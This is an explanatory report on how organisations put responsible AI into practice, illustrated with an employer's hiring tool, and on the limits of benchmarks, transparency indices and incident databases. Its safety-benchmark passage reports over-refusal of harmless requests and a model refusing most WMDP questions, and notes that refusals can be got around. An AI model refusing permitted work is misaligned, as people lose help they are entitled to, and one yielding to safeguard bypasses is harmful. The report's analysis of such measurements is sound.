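Job applicants have no works council and cannot use a complaints channel for employees, but the employer has their contact details. Before renewing the vendor's contract, the employer could pay a random sample of rejected applicants to review the assessment and identify harms it missed. It should then publish their comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. A random sample would include people who would never volunteer for a panel, though some will decline because the company has just rejected them.

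## How the work is done inside organisations and what holds it back

Testing a hiring tool, keeping its logs and asking rejected applicants what an assessment missed all take time, usually from employees who also have other duties. Researchers have been interviewing and surveying these employees since about 2019. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 of these studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that responsible AI has become a more regular part of companies' work, but that the people who do it still lack training, time and support from their managers.

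### What the studies can tell us

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept 161 peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people who work on AI in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two used controlled experiments.

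The review is therefore a better guide to what practitioners find difficult than to what would help them. More than 120 papers report that staff lack expertise, so the problem is clearly common. But with so few experiments, nobody knows how much a training course would improve an employer's fairness tests. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues.

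The participants were mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives two incompatible figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Most of the studies concern predictive systems like the hiring tool, and they provide little evidence about work inside the companies that build the most advanced generative models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

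### Signs of progress

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Developers in later studies usually knew about these concerns and could explain why they mattered. Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 are better evidence. The practitioners described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

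Fairness testing has become more routine. In the early studies, developers found biases "by happenstance" or raised them in "water cooler conversations", and some companies acted only after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, researchers have found specialists with dedicated testing procedures and some developers who test habitually, especially where their employers help them learn the software. Documentation was also patchy and depended on whoever cared enough to write it, but some companies now include it in employees' performance targets.

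A few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found that organisations often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. A vendor in this position may honestly tell an employer that it tests for fairness, even if nobody with that expertise does the testing.

#### What business leaders report

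Surveys of business leaders also show progress. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed leaders in several regions in 2024 and 2025 and placed their organisations on a four-point scale of maturity:

1. The organisation has developed basic responsible-AI practices.
2. It is integrating them into its work.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. Its practices are comprehensive, proactive and fully operational.

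The average rose from about 2.0 to 2.3. It rose most in Latin America, from 1.8 to 2.2, and least in North America, from 2.1 to 2.2. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%.

An average of 2.3 could mean that 70% of organisations were at level 2 and 30% at level 3, or that 35% had barely started and 65% had everything in place. The answers are leaders' own reports about their organisations, and the survey did not cover China.

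The survey also asked which part of the organisation has primary responsibility for AI governance. Dedicated AI governance roles accounted for 17% of the answers in 2025, up three percentage points from 14%. The highlights of Stanford HAI's report misstate this as 17% growth in such roles, but the question didn't measure how many people hold these jobs. Risk and compliance departments rose more, from 13% to 19%, while information security remained first at 21%. The share of organisations where no department was responsible fell from 9% to 5%.

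Another survey suggests that having an AI policy does not ensure that it works well. For *The AI Governance Gap*, the AAA-ICDR Institute, part of an American arbitration organisation, surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $100 million. Of those surveyed, 87% had formal AI governance principles or policies, but only 22% said that these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% reported good structures but inconsistent execution.

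Only 13% of the companies that Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied say in their public documents that they align their strategy with a formal AI governance framework. Others may have an internal policy that follows no outside framework, but a job applicant can see only what the company publishes.

### Which risks get attention

The Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey asked organisations which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The last column of this table divides the second figure by the first:

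| Risk, 2025 | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 43% |

Organisations pay most attention to risks that could hurt them directly. Inaccurate output wastes their money, and a security breach can stop their business. Unfairness and environmental damage mainly harm other people, and fewer organisations consider these risks relevant or act on them. Some have good reason. For example, a company that uses AI only to forecast demand for spare parts has little cause to test for discrimination, unlike an employer that uses it to screen job applicants.

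The share of organisations that considered fairness relevant also fell, from 34% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the share mitigating fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%, even though more organisations had a responsible-AI policy in 2025. A different mix of respondents could account for part of the fall, but the number of organisations with a policy is still a poor measure of how much work they do on any particular harm.

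Higher maturity scores did not bring more confidence in handling failures. In both years, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. Among these, the share that rated their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that thought it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. The incidents may have become harder to handle, or organisations may have raised their standards.

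### What holds practitioners back

#### Knowledge

Even people whose job is responsible AI often lack the expertise to do it well. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

This approach makes it easy for a bad tool to pass. Suppose an unfair hiring tool has a 20% chance of passing each of ten unrelated tests. The chance that it passes at least one is:

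1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. But a hiring tool that isn't given an applicant's sex can still mark people down for career breaks, which are more common among women.

Knowledge gaps are also the obstacle business leaders mention most. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51% a year earlier. Organisations that have just written a policy may be discovering how much expertise it requires, so the rise does not necessarily mean that staff know less.

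#### Time and staff

More than 120 of the reviewed papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Engineers who could test a model for fairness are usually busy building the next one. Product teams often set the deadlines, and participants in two recent studies said unreasonable time limits had made their bias checks superficial. Practitioners who try to make up for missing colleagues take on work outside their own roles, which the reviewers link to burnout.

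Start-ups find this work even harder. In a 2021 study, people at small companies understood why they should test their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. An employer that uses a specialised hiring tool may be buying from such a company, and the vendor's engineers may get time for bias testing only if the employer demands test results for each demographic group.

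#### Authority

Senior managers often resist practitioners' advice when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies have considered boards to review risky systems, but such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or a place in the development process. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* likewise lists the "power to act" among four common barriers in the literature.

Suppose the employer's analyst finds that the hiring tool misses half of the qualified applicants who trained abroad. The analyst can report this, but only someone with the authority to postpone the launch can act on it. If the head of recruitment has already promised the tool to every branch by Monday, a better fairness test won't stop the launch.

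#### Tools that fit no product in particular

Guidelines and software for responsible AI are too general for the products people are building, according to more than 100 papers. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to apply guidelines from large technology companies because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

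Most fairness software tests a finished model's predictions and offers little help with earlier choices, such as whether a hiring tool should predict which applicants recruiters would invite to interview or how well applicants would do the job.

Some researchers have tried to solve this by designing tools with the people who will use them. Of the 161 papers, 19 proposed something for a particular product, field or stage of work. One team worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms from a language-model application while they are prototyping it. Catching harms this early is sensible because problems are easier to fix at that stage. However, a tool designed with ten practitioners may suit few others, and it takes longer to make than a general checklist.

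#### Is it really a shortage of resources?

Executives give a somewhat different account. When AAA-ICDR asked leaders what most separates effective from ineffective AI governance, 68% chose close collaboration between legal, technical and business teams. Adequate resources came last, at 6%. The institute concludes that a lack of resources is not the problem.

A shortage of resources can be a serious obstacle even if it affects nearly every organisation and so doesn't explain why some do better than others. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, 48% of respondents named resource or budget constraints as a main obstacle. Executives set the budgets, so they have some reason to blame other causes. Collaboration also takes time, since a lawyer who attends a hiring tool's review has less time for other work.

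The institute's figures show that money alone would not be enough. IT departments take part in AI governance decisions at 80% of the organisations, but legal and compliance teams do so at only 35%. An employer could hire three more analysts and still learn from its lawyer a week before launch that it cannot legally use different cut-off scores for men and women.

### How policy and daily work come apart

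An organisation can have a policy that its staff support and still carry on as before. Sociologists use the term decoupling when formal policy and daily work have little effect on each other. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977 how organisations adopt rules and departments because outsiders expect them to, then keep these from interfering with the work, which can happen without anyone lying. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) reports that 75% of organisations have adopted policies on using AI, but that fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse.

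#### Incentives

Employees pay attention to what their managers measure. If an employer judges its recruitment department by how quickly it fills vacancies, a recruiter who rereads applications that the hiring tool rejected will look slow, and the benefit will go to an applicant whom the manager will never meet.

The Institute of Business Ethics and its research partner Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their organisations help people use generative AI. Some said that adopting AI seemed more important than using it responsibly, according to CheckPoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026). Many also said their organisations put too little emphasis on teaching people to think critically about AI output.

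The researchers describe tensions between enabling people to use AI and controlling how they use it, between approving a technology and holding people accountable, and between efficiency and culture. They see these as forces to balance rather than problems to solve. That is reasonable advice for an organisation that takes both sides seriously. But if managers reward only one side, the organisation will favour that side regardless of its policy.

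#### Unclear ownership

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, is a useful case because it had published AI principles and had strong reasons to take them seriously. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 people there in late 2023 about transparency and explainability, mostly in the systems that recommend programmes to viewers. The study also included a workshop with six participants.

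The interviewees disagreed about who was responsible. Some named the Responsible AI group, and others the legal department or the people who write editorial policy. One said, "I have no idea who's responsible now." Another thought everyone was, but a colleague pointed out that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes the same pattern at other organisations, where responsibility is "widely shared but rarely owned".

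This confusion affects when the work gets done. One interviewee said that colleagues often had not thought about explainability until the prototype stage. By then, adding an explanation may mean rebuilding part of the system.

At the BBC, several departments had to approve work on algorithms, and teams recorded their choices in decision logs. One interviewee said that needing approval forced people to be open about their decisions. Even with such procedures, an organisation can have many people checking a system but nobody responsible for making sure it is explainable.

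In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework meant to clarify roles. Cools suggests it could serve as a model for other media organisations, but the study's interviews took place before then and cannot show whether it worked. The first interviewees came through one contact and others through referrals, so the study may have missed departments where people thought less about AI ethics.

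#### Box-ticking

Practitioners in several studies feared that their work would become a "check-the-box" exercise. A form can cause this by accepting answers that need no evidence. If an employer's review form includes the question "Has the team considered fairness?", a busy project manager can truthfully tick "yes" after a five-minute conversation. If the form instead requires the impact ratio from the last test, the date of the test and the name of the person who accepted the result, the manager has to find out whether anyone ran a test.

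Law can encourage box-ticking as well. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how American companies responded to laws against workplace discrimination. The laws were unclear about what employers had to do, so companies built personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law.

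This history is especially relevant to hiring tools. An employer might show a court its AI policy, committee minutes and vendor's certificate, and a judge might accept them as evidence of care without asking whom the tool rejected. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should require organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. That evidence would be harder to produce without doing the work, though a skilled lawyer could still make a weak decision sound well considered.

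#### Nobody can see it happening

Decoupling can last because managers do not know about it. Some leaders interviewed by the Institute of Business Ethics recognised that they had no clear way to verify how employees used AI. In the AAA-ICDR survey, only 22% of respondents were very confident that they could give a regulator, auditor or court enough evidence of their governance decisions.

Organisations also tend to oversee a system less after development and testing. AAA-ICDR found that 72% of organisations apply governance during development and testing, 37% when deciding whether a system is ready to deploy, 44% when monitoring it afterwards, and 4% when retiring it. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool controls only the later stages, where governance is less common.

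Retiring a hiring tool can affect applicants. When an employer changes vendors, it may lose access to the old tool's records while people whom that tool rejected can still sue. The employer should obtain a copy before the contract ends.

### The business case and its limits

Practitioners who need money for responsible AI often tell their managers that it will benefit the business. Deng and colleagues list several versions of this argument: responsible AI may protect the company's reputation and long-term profits, satisfy customers who ask for it, or prepare the company for regulation. Practitioners can also try to make the work cheaper by fitting it into existing routines.

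Some evidence supports the claim that investing in AI ethics pays. In a survey of 915 executives for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*, organisations that invested more in AI ethics reported higher operating profits and better returns on their AI investments. This is a correlation. Profitable companies may invest more in ethics because they have more money to spend, or good management might cause both. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the research, and IBM sells products for governing AI.

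The Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey found more mixed results. In 2025, 36% of respondents said their responsible-AI policies had improved business operations, 30% said they had increased customer trust, and 25% said they had reduced incidents. But 20% saw no significant effect, and 16% said the policies had slowed products down. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and those who had argued for a policy would hope to see benefits.

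Even if responsible AI pays on average, a particular repair may not. Suppose the hiring tool underrates applicants who trained abroad, and fixing this would cost the employer €30,000 a year. A lawsuit would cost €500,000, and the repair would reduce the yearly chance of one from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is:

(0.03 − 0.01) × €500,000 = €10,000

A manager who relied only on the business case would leave the tool as it is. If a new law required employers to tell applicants about such tools, more applicants would complain. The chance of a lawsuit would rise to 9% without the repair and stay at 1% with it. The expected saving would become €40,000, and the manager would approve the repair, even though the unrepaired tool does applicants the same harm with or without the law.

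Several of the reviewed studies warn against relying on the profit motive. They describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or acted ethically only when it suited the business. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank (2024) also object to putting principles into practice merely to speed up the adoption of AI or create trust.

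The warning is right about what should justify the work, but practitioners need not stop using the financial argument. An analyst who gets a budget for fairness tests by mentioning lawsuits can use it to find problems that would never lead to a lawsuit. The employer may then refuse to pay for fixing those problems because the fixes would not save it money. It can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which harms it will repair regardless of savings.

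Outsiders can also change the result of this calculation. In two studies, work on explainability gained support once customers visibly asked for it. The hiring vendor's customers are employers, so applicants have to rely on employers to ask on their behalf. Regulation works more directly. Practitioners often use it to win support, particularly in companies that already have strong compliance departments, and many papers report that companies invested merely because they expected a law. By the same reasoning, the EU probably made some of these budgets harder to defend when it postponed its requirements for hiring tools.

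### Whether "gap" is the right word

Most of this research describes a gap between principles and practice, in which organisations know what they should do but lack the training, money or will to do it. Ruster and Davis (2025) question this picture in *The Gaps that Never Were*. They argue that it has led to many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks meant to close the gap, yet the problem persists. That alone is weak evidence against the picture, because even a good toolkit will fail if nobody has time to use it.

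Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what responsibility requires when they meet a particular dataset, user or problem, and that their profession and employer affect what they notice. On this view, principles are not finished instructions that organisations carry out well or badly.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, including developers, researchers, investigators and people from support organisations. Nearly everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, yet the interviewees reached opposite conclusions about what that required. The field is a good choice for study because the profit motive, which one can blame when a technology company ignores its principles, is a less likely explanation here.

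One interviewee's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, who investigates trafficking on the dark web, wanted to combine as much data as possible. They followed privacy law when storing data, but thought that the seriousness of the crime outweighed privacy when people were being exploited.

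The investigator and the chatbot's designers disagree about what privacy is for. The designers think being traceable puts a person in danger, while the investigator sees it as a way to find people. The usual account is that the investigator knows the privacy principle but fails to apply it, so more training might help. But the investigator also labelled data, audited its origins and checked for bias, and would probably do well on many checklists.

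The usual account also does not easily cover decisions that leave nothing to inspect. Another team considered adding photographs to a tool for workers, to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team left the photographs out because it decided they could put workers at risk. An auditor who examines the finished tool will see no sign that anyone considered photographs.

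Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. The table gives an example of each from their interviews and an invented one from the employer with the hiring tool:

| Point of loss | In work against trafficking | At the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: people do not see a problem | An investigator had little to say when asked about racial profiling | The analyst treats low scores for foreign degrees as noise in the data |
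| Judgement: something else matters more | A specialist in supply-chain software said that revenue had to come first | The head of recruitment decides that speed matters more than a second reading |
| Action: people lack the means, or leave it to others | A researcher wanted to work alongside a tool's future users but lacked the money and mandate | The vendor tells the employer that fairness depends on how customers use the tool |
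| Materialisation: the solution does not last or reach users | Organisations stopped maintaining some tools after staff left | Second readings end when the manager who introduced them changes jobs |

Each loss needs a different remedy. Training might help the analyst, but it wouldn't address the vendor's excuse, which needs a contract clause. Someone from outside the recruitment department, or someone with a foreign degree, might help more than a course by asking why those scores were low.

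The BBC interviews fit this account. Editorial staff connected transparency with journalistic standards, technical staff with understanding and improving their algorithms, and legal staff with compliance. Even if all three groups had faithfully put transparency into practice, they would have done different things.

The study is limited to what 14 people said about their own work, and none of them spoke as a victim of trafficking. Some ran out of money, lacked a mandate or saw a project end when colleagues left, problems that Deng and colleagues also found across the industry.

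The word "gap" still suits failures to follow a clear rule, such as when the employer requires the hiring tool to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and nobody runs the test. But if its policy says only that it treats applicants fairly, the rule is unfinished, and the people who choose the data, the measure and the cut-off decide what it means. The employer's record of the measures it rejected should therefore also cover any data it chose not to collect, so that an applicant's lawyer or the next head of recruitment can question the decision.

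## What benchmarks, indices and incident counts can show

Most people outside an organisation never see its records of tests and decisions, so they have to judge how responsibly it handles AI from published numbers. Researchers score AI models on benchmarks, rate developers on how much they disclose, and count incidents in which AI causes harm. These numbers often measure something narrower than their names suggest.

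### Whether a score measures what its name says

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI models. It has construct validity if its scores track the quality it aims to measure, which psychologists call a construct. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, points out that benchmark scores influence release decisions and purchasing guidelines, although researchers rarely check what the scores measure.

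It is hard to check whether a benchmark measures what it should if its makers never defined what that was. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a close analysis of four fairness benchmarks for language software, all of which had severe weaknesses in defining what they measured. Of the roughly 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit that found similar problems in tests of ability. Nearly all of the 445 tests had a weakness in the concept, the measure or the claims drawn from the scores.

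#### Fairness

BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of prejudice or because it reads carelessly. An unprejudiced model that guessed among the three options would score 33% on questions like this. A model that reads carefully could score 100% and still rank women's CVs lower than men's.

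In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and both should correlate less with tests of other concepts. BBQ is a bias benchmark, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

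A second benchmark has the model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details that include race and gender, and lowers its score if the predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned about real income inequality may therefore score worse than one that has not.

The design of a test also affected the results. Scores for race and gender from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for gender from two different benchmarks. If the hiring tool's vendor quotes a good "gender bias" score for the underlying model, the employer learns little about how the tool will treat women who apply.

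#### Safety

Many safety benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless, so researchers have also built over-refusal benchmarks, which count refusals of harmless requests. Among the models that Desai and colleagues tested, those that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. A refusal score alone cannot show whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or refuses too many of both.

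Refusals can also distort tests of dangerous knowledge. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. When the researchers put 1,000 of them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused to answer 666, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score might therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it has it and would reveal it to someone who got around the refusals.

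Benchmarks in the same safety category often ranked the models quite differently. Safety may have several parts that vary independently, so this disagreement does not prove the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 68% of safety benchmarks test a single exchange with the model, which is a poor guide to how an AI agent handles an application over many steps.

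#### Transparency

Researchers can count what a company publishes more easily than they can check whether it is true or whether anyone can use it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of developers' openness, sometimes gives a developer a point for stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it. Such a disclosure is honest and tells people whom to ask, but it doesn't provide the missing information, such as how much electricity a model's training consumed.

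### One score for trustworthiness

A buyer with 12 separate scores may want to combine them into one. Suppose the employer is choosing between two hiring tools and has a valid score out of 100 for each tool's fairness and privacy:

| | Fairness | Privacy | Equal weights | 70% fairness, 30% privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 81 |
| Tool B | 65 | 95 | 80 | 74 |

Tool B wins with equal weights, and Tool A wins if fairness counts for 70%. If *w* is the weight on fairness, the tools tie when:

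90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 65*w* + 95(1 − *w*), which gives *w* ≈ 0.58

The tests cannot show whether fairness deserves 50% or 60% of the weight, and a vendor that sets the weights can often determine which tool wins. An average can also hide a low score on one quality behind a high score on another. With equal weights, for example, Tool B would still win if its fairness score fell to 56. The employer could prevent this by setting a pass mark for each quality before comparing totals.

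Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to make the scoring of trustworthiness less subjective with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. They draw an AI system as a network whose nodes are its components and the ethical requirements they affect, with arrows to show which nodes rely on which. The algorithm then passes scores along the arrows:

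score(*p*) = (1 − α)/*N* + α × the sum of score(*q*)/*L*(*q*) over every node *q* that points to *p*

Here *N* is the number of nodes, *L*(*q*) is the number of arrows leaving *q*, and α is usually 0.85. A node scores highly if other high-scoring nodes rely on it. A variant called TrustRank gives the starting share (the first term) only to "seed" nodes that people have judged trustworthy.

The choice of seeds can reverse the result. In the researchers' example of a hypothetical system, two aspects of transparency swap places:

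| Nodes chosen as seeds | Traceability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| The three aspects of transparency | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Three of the system's components | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing seeds reintroduces human judgement. The larger problem is that the calculation doesn't test whether a component works. The scores also add up to 1 across the network, so a system made entirely of bad components has the same total as an excellent one. The method might help testers find the components on which many others depend, but a buyer can't use it to decide which of two systems to trust.

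### Responsible-AI benchmarks that developers leave out

Stanford HAI checked whether developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of responsible AI. Out of 63 possible results in each category, developers had reported 36 for capability but only five for responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two responsible-AI results.

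A cell in the table can be empty even if someone ran the test. Stanford HAI notes that developers carry out internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The table also depends on which benchmarks its compilers chose and where they looked. It has no responsible-AI result for xAI's Grok 4.1, but Desai and colleagues list WMDP as reported in that model's release.

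Later releases show no clear move towards fuller reporting. Desai and colleagues checked 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for a set of benchmarks they had chosen. Only GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a reported BBQ score, and for two of the three it was the only bias benchmark reported. OpenAI reported BBQ for GPT-5 in August 2025, but not for GPT-5.2 in December or GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It still reported a different safety benchmark, StrongREJECT, for GPT-5.2, but without the missing BBQ scores readers cannot compare the three models on bias.

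Even a reported result may be hard to interpret. Stanford HAI describes two benchmarks that both produce a "hallucination rate", roughly how often a model makes things up. On one, which tests models on summarising documents, the 15 leading models had rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. On the other, which tests models on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law and health, 26 models had rates between 22% and 94%. The benchmarks cover different sets of models and their scales are not comparable, but a vendor could truthfully advertise whichever figure sounded better.

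Models may also have seen the questions before. None of the 13 developers in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their test data. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's items were in the training data and the model had memorised the answers, while it could answer 70% of the rest. Its score would be:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

Filling in the table would help most with qualities that mean much the same everywhere, such as resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. It would help less with fairness because, as Stanford HAI points out, a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one.

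### The transparency index that fell from 58 to 40

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies that build foundation models, also called general-purpose models. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers also changed the index, so the fall alone does not show that companies became much more secretive.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Two researchers independently decide whether a company has disclosed enough to earn each point, and they agreed on 89.4% of these decisions in 2025. The company can then reply with corrections or new information, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

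Every indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much by disclosing its water use as by publishing an evaluation of its model's risks. Only four of the 13 companies had published such an evaluation when they released their model.

The three editions differ in several ways:

| Edition | Average | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 |
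| 2024 | 58 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

#### What changed besides conduct

The researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria but still describes the lower scores as a decline in companies' transparency.

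The group of companies changed too. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower in 2025. Without AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly, the average for the other eight fell from 52.9 in 2024 to 47.1 in 2025, a drop of about 6 points, compared with 17 in the headline figures.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Writing a report lets a company reveal things no outsider could find, but the companies willing to write one may also have been more open to begin with. Mistral, which wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, fell from 55 to 18. It had also switched from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

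#### What companies stopped disclosing

Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. Wan and colleagues compared companies' disclosures in 2024 and 2025 on the nine indicators that had not changed. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many it used.

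These examples show that several companies withheld information of a kind they had previously published, but not how much transparency fell across the industry. The researchers could measure that by scoring the companies' 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, at least where the old reports covered the same subject.

Ten of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, are missing from the index's 2025 edition. One of them said its team was too busy to write a report, so a score partly reflects how much staff time a company will spend on the index. The index also scores only the developer of the underlying model. A vendor could build a hiring tool on a model from IBM, the top scorer, without telling applicants anything about the tool.

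### What a company's silence means

The same difficulty affects studies of companies that use AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO reviewed the public documents of 2,972 companies and found that 40% reported that the board or a committee oversees AI. Only 12.4% had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models.

*New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) overlooks the possibility that some of the other companies have policies they don't publish. Fowler writes that 97% of companies in an earlier sample of 1,000 from the same project "failed to consider" the environmental impact of their AI systems when deciding whether to deploy them. Public documents can establish only that these companies disclosed no evidence of having considered it.

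If the published statements are true, 12.4% is the lowest possible share of companies with a human-oversight policy, and the highest is 100%. Researchers could narrow this range by asking a random sample of the silent companies to show their policies in confidence. Suppose 30% of them could produce one. The estimate would then be:

12.4% + 0.30 × 87.6% ≈ 39%

A company's silence is stronger evidence about some practices than others. Few companies have a reason to publish their register of AI models, so the 2.7% probably understates how many keep one. By contrast, only 16% of companies let users ask them to delete their data and stop processing it with AI. If others would agree to such a request but never mention it, the option is of little use, because most users won't think to ask.

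Disclosure of a risk can also increase even if the risk itself hasn't changed. Fowler reports that 72% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Their use of AI may have become riskier, or investors may have started asking about AI risk, and the figures alone don't show which.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases record harm that has happened or nearly happened. Human editors review submissions to the public AI Incident Database and decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to collect incidents from news reports in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

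The OECD monitor found more incidents in one month than the AI Incident Database recorded in a year. The difference comes largely from how they collect cases. Human review produces better records but is slower, and it favours prominent events and English-language media. Automated collection covers more countries but finds only incidents that journalists have written about. Both databases also add cases to earlier years, so recent totals may change.

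Entries in an incident count can represent very different amounts of harm. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, fraudsters used AI-generated videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. All of these scams might count as one incident, with the same weight as a chatbot's offensive reply that briefly embarrassed its developer.

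Hiring tools are likely to be underrepresented in incident counts. The OECD's definition of an incident includes violations of human rights and labour rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool would qualify. But rejected applicants usually don't know that a tool was involved, and news outlets rarely report ordinary rejections.

#### Why the rise is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

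recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that someone records

The total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Different assumptions about use and recording give very different answers about whether AI became more dangerous:

| Uses of AI | Share of harmful events recorded | Harmful events per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Up 30% | Up 20% | About the same |
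| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |

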